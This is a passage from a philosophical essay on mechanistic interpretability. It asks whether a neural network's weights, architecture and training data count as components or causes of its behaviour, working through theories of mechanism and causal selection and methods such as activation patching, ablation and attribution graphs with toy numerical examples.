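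A transformer is just as easy to divide badly. A researcher could lump together half of one head, a third of another and a few neurons from a feed-forward layer, and the lump would pass both experiments as long as it contained enough that mattered. We could insist on the units that specialists already use, but Franklin-Hall thinks that this only describes what scientists do, without explaining why some divisions are better. It would also be a weak defence in interpretability, where specialists doubt that heads and neurons are the right units.

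Her objection also affects the result for the weights. The query matrix fails when tested alone, but "the head", meaning the matrix together with the numbers it helps to produce, passes, and the matrix is included as part of it. Similarly, in the architecture, softmax would pass if tested together with the shares it produces. Whether a weight or a formula counts as a component therefore depends partly on how the researcher groups things before the experiment.

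She also points out that "changing a component" can mean changing the input it receives or changing how it responds to its inputs. A researcher does the first to a head by altering the activations it reads, and the second by editing its weights. On her reading, the top-down experiment records only a part's output, and nothing in it corresponds to a change in how the part responds, so the weights cannot pass it.

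### Components between an input and an output

Craver and colleagues respond to the objection about interventions by describing a mechanism as a process that runs from an input to an output. They replace the original test with four conditions that together suffice to show that something is a component.

| Condition | What it requires | Experiment on the induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition | With the usual input, blocking the part's activity prevents or alters the output | Give the network K R T M K R, remove the head's output, and see whether it still predicts T |
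| Stimulation | Producing the activity artificially produces the output | Give it K P T M K R, insert the head's output from K R T M K R, and see whether it predicts T |
| Activation | When the input leads to the output, the activity occurs | Give it K R T M K R and record the head's activity while it predicts T |
| Matching | The activity is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all the experiments | Insert only outputs that the head produces on real prompts |

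The matching condition deals with the problem of enormous and tiny changes. Extreme stimulation can kill the worm's touch neuron, but brushing the worm's head only makes the neuron fire faster. Similarly, multiplying the scale factor by ten ruins the network's prediction, but probably no ordinary prompt makes the factor ten times larger. A fair experiment would use the factor's value from another prompt. If this lowered the scores of 2, 1 and 0 by only 5 per cent, the largest share of attention would fall from about 0.67 to 0.65, which might not affect the prediction. The scale factor would probably fail the stimulation condition too. Inserting its value from K R T M K R shouldn't make the network predict T, because a single number of this kind doesn't specify a letter.

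According to Craver and colleagues, the four experiments detect that a part lies *causally between* the input and the output, and a separate parthood condition is no longer needed. They also insist that something can be a component without passing these experiments. For example, removing one kidney may have no visible effect because the other takes over. Similarly, if two induction heads in a network do the same job, ablating one could change nothing, so the lack of an effect doesn't show that the head is unimportant.

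Their other example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle that connects the two pedal arms. Removing it makes pedalling useless. But pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and nobody can drive the bicycle forward by stimulating it. Craver and colleagues still count the bracket as a component because it is part of an event between the pedalling and the movement. They add that every known mechanism depends on stable structures like this.

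Weights and wiring resemble the bottom bracket. They are necessary, they don't change with the prompt, and they take part in every step between the prompt and the prediction. They are therefore components on this account, even though they fail the activation experiment. Softmax, the mask and the formula for layer normalisation presumably are too. The revision therefore reverses the strict test's result for the architecture as well as for the weights.

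### What "between" means

Baumgartner and Casini reply that the revised conditions can show that something is a component but never that it isn't one, so they can't be used to criticise an explanation for including too much. They also argue that "causally between" has three possible meanings, none of which fits the rest of the account. The three give different results for a network.

On the *path* reading, a part is between the input and the output if the input affects it and it affects the output. This reading includes the head's activity and the scale factor but excludes the weights and the wiring, because the prompt doesn't affect them. It also makes some of the conditions redundant, since the activation experiment together with either the inhibition or the stimulation experiment would be enough to establish such a path.

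On the *process* reading, a change in the input must also be able to pass through the part and change the output. Baumgartner and Casini give the example of a drug that lowers testosterone, which causes hair growth when it falls below a certain level. If the drug can't lower testosterone that far, it never makes hair grow this way, even though the drug affects testosterone and testosterone affects hair. The scale factor may be similar, if it varies too little between prompts to change which letter the network ranks first.

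Baumgartner and Casini then construct a case that meets all four of the revised conditions although no influence travels through the part. The input affects the part only under one background condition, and the part affects the output only under others. The experimenter tests these effects under different background conditions, so every experiment succeeds. An interpretability researcher could easily make the same mistake by ablating a head on one set of prompts, recording its activity on another, and concluding that it carries information from the prompt to the prediction. To avoid this, Baumgartner and Casini recommend keeping the background stable and blocking the other routes. In a network, a researcher could change the prompt while holding the other heads' outputs, and any other route to the prediction, at their original values, and see whether the prediction still changes.

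On the *modulation* reading, a component can also be something that influences how the input leads to the output without being affected by the input. The bottom bracket is a component only on this reading, and so are a network's weights and wiring. But gravity, oxygen and moderate temperatures also become components, as would a network's electricity supply and the cooling of its chips. Baumgartner and Casini argue that so many components would make the notion almost trivial. Admitting only parts of the object that acts would keep the bracket, which is part of the bicycle, and exclude gravity, but it would bring back the reliance on a whole object that the revision was meant to avoid.

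This is a serious problem for a general theory of mechanisms. Craver and colleagues didn't want to rely on a whole object because some mechanisms, such as erosion on a riverbank, don't have one. The problem is less serious for anyone explaining a neural network, because a network has a boundary. The formula output = f(input; architecture, weights) lists what is inside that boundary and leaves out the power supply.

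| Part | Original test, read strictly | Path reading | Process reading | Modulation reading, limited to parts of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head's activity | Component | Component | Component | Component |
| Scale factor | Component | Component | Depends on how much it varies | Component |
| Wiring between layers | Background | Background | Background | Component |
| Query matrix | Background | Background | Background | Component |

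Baumgartner and Casini's own theory excludes the bottom bracket. They define a behaviour's components, roughly, as a smallest set of its parts such that nothing can change the behaviour without also changing at least one of them. The bracket and the bicycle's movement have no causes in common, so the bracket isn't a component. A network's wiring and weights are excluded for the same reason, at least when prompts are the only causes considered. Training complicates this because it changes both the weights and the behaviour.

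The modulation reading, limited to parts of the network, is the most useful for explaining how a network completes a pattern. A list of activations would show that the head attended to the earlier T but not why, which depends on the weights, softmax and the order of the layers. The path and process readings suit the narrower question of why the output differs between two prompts. But on every reading in the table, the query matrix and the wiring get the same result. Anyone who wants to cite the weights and take the architecture as given needs some other reason, such as a difference in how finely each controls what the network does.

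## Choosing among factors that all make a difference

A researcher can stop the two-layer network from predicting T after K R T M K R by removing its induction head. Removing softmax, so that each head weights positions by their raw scores, would probably stop it too. Each experiment would show that the prediction depends on the part it removes, but neither would show which part an explanation should cite.

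Philosophers call this the problem of *causal selection*. Kronfeldner, in *How norms make causes*, distinguishes the question of why and how people include only some of a phenomenon's causes when they explain it from the question of what a cause is. David Lewis, who defined causation by what would have happened without the cause, wrote in 1973 that he had nothing to say about the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which people select causes. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, considers this at least an exaggeration. Psychologists have since found regular patterns in how people select causes, and some of these patterns seem to serve a purpose.

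### Abnormal causes

The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* that courts rely on distinctions people draw in everyday life. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, names abnormality and choice as their two main principles. Roughly, people single out as causes departures from the normal course of things and deliberate human acts. As Lipton explains in *Causation Outside the Law*, Hart and Honoré held that the line between causes and "mere conditions" is often a matter of fact rather than legal policy.

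Experiments support the principle of abnormality. In one scenario that Woodward describes, staff are allowed to take pens from a secretary's desk but faculty are not. A member of each group takes one, and the secretary then can't write down an important message. People rate the faculty member's action as more of a cause than the staff member's, although the problem wouldn't have occurred without both. Rarity has the same effect as rule-breaking. When lightning strikes dry leaves and starts a fire, people pick the lightning as the cause. But when either of two factors would have been enough on its own, people pick the more normal one.

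Icard and colleagues proposed a formula in 2017 that fits both patterns. For a factor C that is either present or absent,

score(C) = N × P(C absent) + S × P(C present)

N is the probability that the effect would disappear if someone removed C, and S is the probability that it would appear if someone introduced C. P(C present) is how often C is present in general. Suppose that 10 per cent of prompts contain a repeated pair of letters, that 99 per cent of the networks under discussion use softmax, and that completing a pattern requires both. (These numbers are invented, as are all the others in this section.) N is then 1 for each factor, and S is the frequency of the other factor:

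score(repetition) = 1 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.999

score(softmax) = 1 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.109

The behaviour needs softmax just as much as it needs the repetition. The scores differ only because softmax is common.

If two heads do the same job and both are active, removing either has no effect, so N is 0, S is 1 and the score is the share of prompts on which the head is active. A head that is active on 80 per cent of prompts scores 0.8, and a backup that is active on 20 per cent scores 0.2. The formula predicts that people will cite the head that is active more often.

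By the standard of abnormality, most of the architecture is background, but only while it is ordinary. Someone who builds the first network with a new attention function will naturally cite that function when the network does something odd. The same goes for the training setup, where people cite a corrupted file in the data rather than a typical learning rate.

Woodward suggests that one purpose of these judgments is to identify the best place to intervene. This makes sense when something has gone wrong, since replacing a corrupted file is easier than redesigning attention. But abnormality is a poor guide to how a network works. If a company forbids the use of a dataset tomorrow, a network it trained on that dataset yesterday will still compute exactly what it did before. If softmax went out of fashion, its abnormality score would rise, but it would do the same thing inside existing networks.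 Woodward also notes that many causal judgments don't depend on frequency, such as whether a poison killed someone, which has nothing to do with how often other people swallow it.

### Genes and the rest of the cell

Biologists have argued for decades about a similar case. To make a protein, a cell copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA) and then reads the copy to put amino acids in the right order. Changing the DNA can change the protein, but so can interfering with the machinery that does the copying and reading. Proponents of *developmental systems theory* hold that genes are only one part of a large "developmental matrix" that organisms pass on, and that biologists have no good reason to treat them as central. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, calls this view the *causal parity thesis*. DNA and the cell's machinery resemble a neural network's weights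 and architecture. In both cases, neither part is any use without the other, and specialists mostly talk about the DNA or the weights.

In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) tried to show that the parity thesis is false, and that something other than biologists' interests justifies treating genes differently. He distinguished two kinds of cause. A *potential difference-maker* is a factor that would change the effect if someone changed it. An *actual difference-maker* also varies within some real population, and its variation accounts for at least part of the variation in the effect. In the classic experiments on fruit flies, many factors could have altered eye colour, but the only relevant one that differed from fly to fly was a single gene.

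A factor is *the* actual difference-maker only if its variation accounts for all the variation in the effect. In Weber's statement of the definition, individuals with the same value of the factor must have the same value of the effect. Making the factor uniform across individuals must also remove the differences in the effect, and making any other factor uniform must leave the effect unchanged. Waters argued that DNA meets this standard for the population of mRNA molecules in a bacterial cell, because the machinery around the DNA doesn't vary in any relevant way.

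On this account, the role a network's parts play in an explanation depends on the population being compared, much as it depends on the contrast. Among prompts to a single network, the repeated letter makes an actual difference, while the weights, softmax and the training data make only a potential one. Softmax makes an actual difference only in a population where some networks lack it.

The obvious objection is that people choose the population. Waters replied that when we choose one, our interests may decide which effect we ask about, but not what causes it. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, answers that choosing a population also restricts the causes. A fly's eye colour might also depend on a protein present later in its development, but the protein doesn't count as an actual difference-maker because every fly in the experiment had it. Choosing those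 flies therefore excluded the protein before anyone looked for causes.

Northcott is right. A researcher who studies a population of prompts has excluded the weights and the architecture from the factors that could make a difference before running any experiment. This doesn't make the result subjective, just as choosing a contrast doesn't, but the result is not evidence that the architecture is unimportant.

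Weber raises a different problem, which is that biologists describe the role of an RNA sequence in the same terms even when the sequence doesn't vary and so isn't an actual difference-maker. In an experiment that helped to decipher the genetic code, for example, Matthaei and Nirenberg gave a cell extract an artificial RNA that contained only one of the four usual bases. Reticulocytes, the precursors of red blood cells, are another example, because they make only haemoglobin. Waters could reply that RNA would have no special status if all cells were like reticulocytes. Even so, someone who runs one prompt through one network a single time will want to say that the head's output determined which letter came out and that softmax merely made this possible. Nothing varies in that run, so the reason for saying so has to come from what would happen if the head's output or softmax were different.

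### Stability and specificity

Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, describes several ways in which real causal relationships can differ. A relationship is *stable* if it continues to hold when background conditions change. It is *specific*, in one sense, if different values of the cause go with different values of the effect. For example, pressing a different key on an organ produces a different note, whereas switching off the air supply only silences the organ. The organ needs both the keys and the air supply, but only the keys are a specific cause of the note.

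People seem to mean this when they say that the weights contain what a network has learned and the architecture only lets the network use it. Biologists similarly distinguish *instructive* causes, which shape what develops, from *permissive* ones, which only set it going. In *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (2017), Calcott takes up Woodward's suggestion that specificity can clarify this distinction. His cases include a single protein that works as a simple switch but triggers a complex outcome, the formation of an entire body part.

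Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned specificity into a quantity using information theory. Roughly, it is how much we learn about the effect from knowing how someone set the cause:

I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C)

H(E) is the *entropy* of the effect, or how uncertain we are about it before we know C. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability p times −log₂ p. Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits. H(E | C) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know C. We have to set the values of C by intervention, because otherwise C might carry information about E merely by sharing a cause with it.

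Suppose a head can send four signals to the rest of the network, and a researcher inserts each equally often. If each signal leads to a different token, knowing the signal removes all uncertainty about the token, so the signal carries 2 bits. The researcher then holds the signal at the value that produces T and removes the network's layer normalisation on some runs. Removing it always produces the same wrong token.

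| What the researcher sets | How often | What comes out | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head's signal | Four values, each in a quarter of runs | Four different tokens | 2 bits |
| Head's signal | Four values, each in a quarter of runs | Three tokens, because two signals lead to the same one | 1.5 bits |
| Layer normalisation | Present in half of runs, removed in half | T or the wrong token | 1 bit |
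| Layer normalisation | Removed in 1 run in 100 | T or, rarely, the wrong token | 0.08 bits |
| Layer normalisation | Never removed | Always T | 0 bits |

A factor with only two settings can't carry more than 1 bit, even if one of them is disastrous. The last three rows describe the same layer in the same network. Its specificity is 0 bits if we measure what it actually contributes to differences in a population where nobody ever removes it, and 1 bit if we measure what it could contribute. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a cause's specificity isn't well defined until someone assigns a probability to each of its states. A fair comparison of two factors must therefore use the same kind of probabilities for both. A researcher who tries every possible signal from a head but considers only the ordinary setting of the normalisation layer will find the head more specific, whatever the network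 is like.

The ranking also depends on how finely we describe the effect. Suppose we record only whether the network got the right answer, T. One signal in four leads to T, so the head's signal now carries about 0.81 bits. Layer normalisation, removed in half of runs, still carries 1 bit. It is therefore the more specific cause of whether the network gets the token right, even though the head is the more specific cause of which token the network produces. Benchmarks usually record whether the answer is right, so someone explaining a benchmark score can't assume that specificity favours the weights or the signals they produce.

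### Whether other factors are specific too

The usual reply to the argument from specificity is that genes are not the only specific causes. In animals, plants and fungi, cells often cut pieces out of a gene's RNA copy before using it to make a protein, and by cutting in different places they can make several proteins from one gene. The agents that do this *splicing* also affect the order of the amino acids. Waters accepted that they are actual difference-makers in these organisms, but he held that DNA and mRNA are more specific. Griffiths and colleagues used their measure to test such claims and identified several difficulties for them, especially in development. Weber (2017), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, argues that defenders of genes can meet those difficulties, so the dispute remains open.

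Networks have their own equivalents of splicing. If an engineer rearranged four entries of the vocabulary, the same output would print as a different word under each arrangement. Four equally likely arrangements would carry 2 bits, as much as the head's four signals, even though the vocabulary is part of the architecture.

The training data can be at least as specific. Suppose four versions of a dataset differ only in which city they name as the capital of an imaginary country, and a network trained on each version gives the city named in its data. The choice of dataset then carries 2 bits of information about the answer. Other parts of the training setup probably behave more like switches. A bad learning rate can ruin a network, but it is hard to imagine someone using the learning rate to choose which capital the network names. Parts of the training setup therefore differ in how specific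 they are, and so do parts of the architecture.

Weber proposes to solve the biological version of this problem by measuring specificity only over changes that *biologically normal interventions* could produce. These exclude changes that would not occur in the normal life of organisms, but include some that don't occur in the population at hand, so the RNA in a reticulocyte can still count as a specific cause even though it never varies there. Weber thinks that without such a limit Woodward's notion lets in too many causes.

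The best argument for citing learned structure and taking the architecture as given comes from a similar limit on which changes to consider. Further training changes the weights, and users change the prompts, but neither replaces softmax or rearranges the vocabulary. Across these normal changes, the weights and activations can be highly specific causes of what the network writes, while the architecture carries no information about it because it stays fixed. This argument gives a reason to treat the weights differently from the architecture, which Craver's test could not do.

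The argument works less well for networks than for cells. Cells were making proteins long before anyone studied them, so biologists can discover which changes are normal. Engineers decide what is normal for a network, and many of them change architectures as part of their job. A new activation function is an unusual change for someone who uses a finished model, but it may be routine for the team designing the next one. The argument also gives no reason to exclude the training data, because developers replace those all the time.

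"Specificity" has a second meaning that can confuse these comparisons. A cause can also be called specific when it has few other effects, so that the relationship approaches one cause for one effect. Bourrat's *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* argues that information-theoretic measures have mostly captured only one of the two concepts, and proposes another measure for the other. Softmax is not very specific in this second sense, because it affects everything the network does, while a head that only completes patterns is much more specific. A head that completes patterns, matches brackets and tracks names might carry many bits about the next token and still be far from one cause with one effect.

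### When the rules disagree

The architecture can be the more stable cause even when the weights are the more specific one. Suppose a researcher trains the two-layer network ten times with different seeds. Removing softmax stops all ten networks from completing patterns. Removing the third head in the second layer stops only two of them, because in the other eight the induction head formed somewhere else. Softmax is therefore a much more stable cause, even though the third head's output is more specific in the two networks where it matters.

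Part of this conflict comes from describing the head by its position. A claim that describes it by its function, such as "Removing the induction head stops the network," might hold for all ten networks. Woodward uses the term *proportionality* for a description of a cause that contains no irrelevant detail. But the researcher should then treat softmax the same way and leave out its exact formula if other functions would work just as well.

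The criteria of abnormality and specificity often rank the training setup differently. Suppose a company retrains its pattern-completing network, and a faulty script shuffles the letters in part of the training text. The new network predicts K where the old one predicted T. People will call the script the cause because it is abnormal. But the script either ran or didn't, so knowing which gives at most 1 bit of information about the predicted letter. The weights of the heads are far more specific, since different weights could have produced any letter in the vocabulary. Under Waters's rule, both the script and the weights made an actual difference between the company's two networks, but neither made one across prompts to the new network.

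These answers are all correct about the network, but they suit different purposes. The company needs to know about the script to repair its data, while a researcher who wants to control the new network's output without retraining it needs to know about the weights. A designer who wants to know whether other networks will also complete patterns should care most about stability. Abnormality depends most on the investigator, because it involves both norms and a choice of what to count as usual. Stability depends least on the investigator, though someone still has to decide which changes in background conditions to consider. Actual difference-making and specificity are facts about the world once someone has fixed a population or a set of probabilities. An explanation that relies on either should state the population or the probabilities, because a reader who chose differently may rank the factors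 differently.

### Causes that interact

We generally cannot avoid the choice by giving every factor a share of the credit, such as 70 per cent for the data and 30 per cent for the architecture. Lewontin (2006) explains why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin was criticising attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment, but his argument applies to any causes that interact.

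Suppose a researcher trains four networks, one for each combination of architecture (one or two attention layers) and training data (text with recurring strings or the same letters shuffled). Each network's score is the percentage of patterns it completes.

| | Shuffled text | Recurring strings |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10 | 20 |
| Two layers | 10 | 90 |

The best network scores 80 points more than the worst. Starting from the worst network, improving the data first adds 10 points, and then adding the second layer adds 70. Adding the layer first adds nothing, and improving the data then adds all 80. Both calculations are correct, and nothing in the table favors either order.

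Scientists often ask instead how much of the variation in the scores goes with each factor. They compare the average for each architecture and each dataset with the overall average, and whatever is left over is the *interaction*. If all four kinds of network are equally common, the data account for about 45 per cent of the variance, the number of layers for 27 per cent and the interaction for the rest. If nine in ten networks train on recurring strings, with one and two layers still equally common, the data's share falls to 14 per cent and the layers' share rises to 77 per cent. The shares change because the mix of networks has changed, even though the four scores in the table are the same.

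Lewontin concluded that this kind of analysis is local, describing a particular population rather than how the causes work in general. A factor may account for a small share of the variance because it is weak or just because it hardly varies. If every network in a survey uses softmax, softmax will account for none of the variance in their scores, and the survey will provide no evidence about what would happen without it. Northcott has since extended the criticism, arguing that analysis of variance is poorly suited to measuring the strength of causes.

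We can't even use the shares to predict how the variance will change when a source of variation disappears. With all four kinds of network equally common, the variance of the scores is about 1,119. If everyone then switches to recurring strings, the data no longer vary, yet the variance rises to 1,225 because the remaining scores are 20 and 90.

The number of bits that the head's signal carries depends on the setting, so it isn't a share that the head contributes by itself either. The signal carried 2 bits with layer normalisation in place. Without normalisation, all four signals led to the same wrong token in the example, so the signal would carry 0 bits.

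Lewontin allowed one exception, for factors whose effects don't depend on each other. If the second layer added 30 points whatever the data, and recurring strings added 10 points whatever the architecture, it would be fair to credit the layer with 30 points and the data with 10. He warned against assuming this independence without evidence. Finding little interaction in one population isn't enough, because the interaction may be larger outside the range the population covers.

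He thought scientists should instead study the *norm of reaction*, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of causes. The four scores above form a small norm of reaction. They support the claim that a second layer adds 70 points when the text contains recurring strings and nothing when it doesn't. A researcher who has trained networks only on recurring strings can still report the 70 points if she states the training data as a condition of the result.

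## Deciding what to hold fixed when analysing a trained network

A researcher can't vary every factor in a network at once, so she has to hold most of them fixed, and her method often determines which ones. If she only overwrites the outputs of attention heads, she may find that a head matters, but not that softmax matters, because she never changes it. Most experiments on networks involve such choices, and researchers can easily make them without noticing.

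### Variables and the functions between them

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the most general account of these methods. It describes a network as a causal model, which consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from the others. The activations are the variables, and the weights and activation function are part of the functions. For example, a neuron's value might be ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are variables and w₁, w₂ and ReLU are part of the function.

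One of their examples is a tiny network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three neurons, here called a, b and c:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

output = ½(a + b + c)

If the inputs are 5 and 3, then a is 2, b is 0, c is 8 and the output is 5.

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simpler causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Geiger and colleagues simplify the tiny network in three steps. They remove c and make the output function add x₁ and x₂ directly. They merge a and b into one variable. They then reduce that variable's many values to two, which record whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The result is a simple rule that outputs x₁ if x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and x₂ otherwise.

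They call removing a variable *marginalisation*, and connect it to the question philosophers ask about how reliably a cause produces its effect if we ignore background variables. After marginalisation, c still affects the output, but its effect is now part of a function in the simpler model, so nobody can intervene on it there. The weights and ReLU were part of a function from the start, so the same was already true of them.

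The theory does allow changes to the functions. A *hard* intervention sets a variable to a value, while a *soft* intervention replaces the function that computes it. Suppose we replace ReLU with a function that returns its input unchanged. For inputs 5 and 3, a is now 2, b is −2 and c is 8, so the output is 4. The network now computes the average. Suppose we instead keep ReLU and change the output weights of a and b from ½ to −½. The output is now 3, and the network computes the smaller number. The first change is to the architecture and the second is to the weights, but in the theory both are soft interventions. Causal abstraction therefore gives no reason to cite the weights and leave out ReLU, just as the strict version of Craver's test gave none.

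The theory also does not require every variable to be an activation. In another example, Geiger and colleagues model a network that predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, and their variables include the quality of the food and the noise in the restaurant. A researcher who had trained many networks could similarly add a variable for the architecture or the dataset, which would then no longer be part of the background.

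### Checking a description from the inside

Researchers test a simpler model of a network by replacing some of the network's activations with their values from a second input. Geiger and colleagues call this an *interchange intervention*, and many others call it activation patching. If the simpler model is right, making the matching change in it should give the same output as the altered network.

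The child's rule fails this test. Suppose the first input is 5 and 3, and the second is 1 and 4. On the second input, a is 0 and b is 3. Inserting these values into the first run gives ½(0 + 3 + 8) = 5.5. Under the rule, these values mean that the second number is larger, so the output should be the second number of the first input, 3. Geiger and colleagues present the rule as an abstraction of the network, but their definition seems to exclude it, because the definition also requires the rule and the network to agree under interventions on a and b.

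A better description is that the network adds half the gap between the numbers to half their sum. The gap is a + b, so setting it to 3 when the sum is 8 should give ½(3 + 8) = 5.5, and it does. Both descriptions predict the right output for every pair of inputs and differ only about what happens inside the network, so someone who saw only inputs and outputs would have no evidence for preferring the second.

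*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. Some popular methods, such as LIME, aim only at behavioural faithfulness. LIME fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input. Geiger and colleagues point out that it gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same behaviour, however different they are inside. LIME therefore takes both the weights and the architecture as given.

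In a larger example, Geiger and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that it could take two pairs of shapes and decide whether both pairs match or both differ. With three possible shapes in each of four places, there are 81 inputs, and so 81² = 6,561 ways to pair an input with one to patch from. Their algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. The network's output matched the algorithm's on every patch they defined, including patches from two other inputs at once.

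They then trained a network on the same task. They could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm. The algorithm fitted only after they found a rotation of the hidden activations that separated the two comparisons. A researcher who considered only single neurons as variables could have concluded that the network did something else. So an analysis also holds its choice of variables fixed, although Geiger and colleagues regard each choice as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

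Perfect agreement is too much to expect from a large model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes work on such models as aiming for *approximate* causal abstraction, which tolerates some mismatch. One measure is the proportion of patches on which the network and the simpler model give the same output. This proportion depends on which patches the researcher chooses to try and how often. If she always patches an input with values from that same input, nothing changes, so the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy and the child's rule would score 100 per cent.

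### Making pieces of the weights the parts

Parameter decomposition makes a different choice about what to take as given. It splits a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, then tries to identify which pieces matter for which inputs. Braun and colleagues (2025) proposed a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition, which *Evaluating Explanations* lists among early attempts to treat explanation as a kind of compression. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) have since developed the approach further.

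In the tiny network, for example, the first layer has six weights, two for each of the neurons a, b and c. We can write these weights as the sum of a *gap piece*, which has the weights of a and b and zeros for c, and a *sum piece*, which has the weights of c and zeros for a and b.

| Inputs | Both pieces | Without the gap piece | Without the sum piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

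The gap piece matters for the inputs 5 and 3 but not for 4 and 4, which have no gap between them. A good decomposition would have many pieces but need only a few for each input, so a researcher could explain a particular output by citing a small part of the weights.

This is the first method here that treats learned weights and fixed architecture differently. A piece of the weights can now be present or absent, so it can count as a part whose removal changes the behaviour. ReLU is not such a part, because it is still the function that the pieces pass through. The method therefore suits someone who wants to cite the weights and take the architecture as given.

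But the method assumes the distinction and so can't justify it. For every pair of positive numbers, removing the gap piece makes the network compute their average, just as removing ReLU did, because the network needs both to turn a signed difference into a gap. A decomposition includes only the gap piece, since no piece of the weights represents ReLU. That is the right result for finding which products of training are responsible for this output, but it leaves out ReLU, which an engineer needs to know about if she plans to change the activation function.

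### The value that replaces an ablated part

Researchers who remove part of a network must replace it with something. Geiger and colleagues list four common choices: zero, the average over a set of inputs, the original value plus random noise, and the value from some other input, which they call a *resample* ablation. These can give very different results even in the tiny network. Suppose a and b each average 1 over some dataset, and a researcher ablates both.

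| Values given to a and b | Output for 5 and 3 | Output for 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | 5 | 4 |
| Zero | 4 | 4 |
| Their averages, 1 and 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Their values for 1 and 4, which are 0 and 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Ablating the neurons to their average has no effect on 5 and 3, because the gap between those numbers happens to be average. With zero ablation, the neurons seem to matter for 5 and 3 but not for 4 and 4, and with average ablation it is the other way round. Both results are valid, because the two ablations address different why-questions. Zero ablation contrasts the actual gap with no gap, and average ablation contrasts it with a typical one.

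The choice of what to hold fixed matters most for claims about circuits. A typical claim is that a few attention heads are enough to produce some behaviour, and the usual evidence is that the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else. In Geiger and colleagues' formal definition, the values that replace everything else are part of the claim. If those values are averages over prompts with the same format, they retain whatever the prompts have in common. For example, if a name should come next at the end of every prompt, parts outside the circuit can still supply that information, and the circuit only needs to determine which name. The same circuit might fail under zero ablation, which removes that information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller et al., 2024) reported that circuit scores depend heavily on choices like these.

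A stricter method, *causal scrubbing*, also tests the connections inside the circuit. It replaces values from outside the circuit with values from random inputs, and values inside it with values from inputs that the researcher's hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is that a head responds only to whether a pair of letters repeats, then replacing its output on one prompt with a repeated pair with its output on another such prompt shouldn't change the network's behaviour. Geiger and colleagues note that even this method never intervenes on the simpler model and uses it only to choose the replacement inputs.

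Backup parts make circuits harder to identify whatever value a researcher picks. *Evaluating Explanations* discusses two further criteria for circuits, *completeness* and *minimality*. A circuit is complete if removing any group of its parts affects the circuit about as much as it affects the whole network. It is minimal if every part makes a difference, at least after some others are removed. Suppose a network completes 90 per cent of patterns with head A, head B or both, and 10 per cent with neither. Head A alone looks like a good circuit because it scores 90 per cent, the same as the whole network. But removing A reduces this circuit's score to 10 per cent and leaves the whole network's at 90, so the circuit is incomplete and should include B. With B added, the circuit is complete, and it is also minimal because each head matters once the other is removed.

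Faithfulness, completeness and minimality can conflict, so no circuit is guaranteed to satisfy all three. These criteria also apply only to things that the researcher has made into removable parts. Softmax isn't one, so a circuit can be "complete" by this definition and still leave out softmax, which the behaviour needs.

### Freezing attention

An ablation changes one part of a network and usually lets everything after it change in response. To prevent this, researchers sometimes use *path patching*, in which they change what one part sends to another while freezing chosen parts at their values on the original input. Geiger and colleagues add that simpler versions of the experiment freeze nothing.

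Freezing part of a network can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. When the tiny network's inputs change from 5 and 3 to 1 and 4, its output falls from 5 to 4. If we freeze a and b at their old values, so that only the sum can change, the output falls by 1.5. If we freeze the sum and let the gap change, the output rises by 0.5. These two changes add up to the total fall of 1, and neither is the "real" effect of changing the inputs. They add up because the output is a plain sum. In a transformer, the parts mostly multiply and divide each other's values, so researchers have to freeze more before the contributions add up.

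Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025), for example, produces *attribution graphs*, which show how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the output. It holds the attention patterns and layer normalisation scale factors at their values on that prompt. Each attention head's output is then a fixed weighted sum of its inputs, so a researcher can work out how much each input contributed.

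Suppose an induction head's attention scores for three positions are 2, 1 and 0, so they receive about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of its attention. The first position holds a T, whose value vector would add 3 points to the network's score for T if that position received all the attention. The other two positions add nothing, so the head adds about 2 points. A graph with frozen attention correctly traces all of them to the earlier T.

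Suppose the head attends to the T only because the letter before it was R, and we remove the information about that R from the key vector. The T's score drops from 2 to 0, its share of attention falls to about 21 per cent, and the head adds only 0.6 points. With attention frozen, the share would stay at 67 per cent, so removing this information would appear to have no effect. The graph shows what information the head moved, but not why it attended to the T. This is a serious omission when comparing K R T M K R with K P T M K R, because the T follows an R only in the first prompt, and that is what makes the head attend to it.

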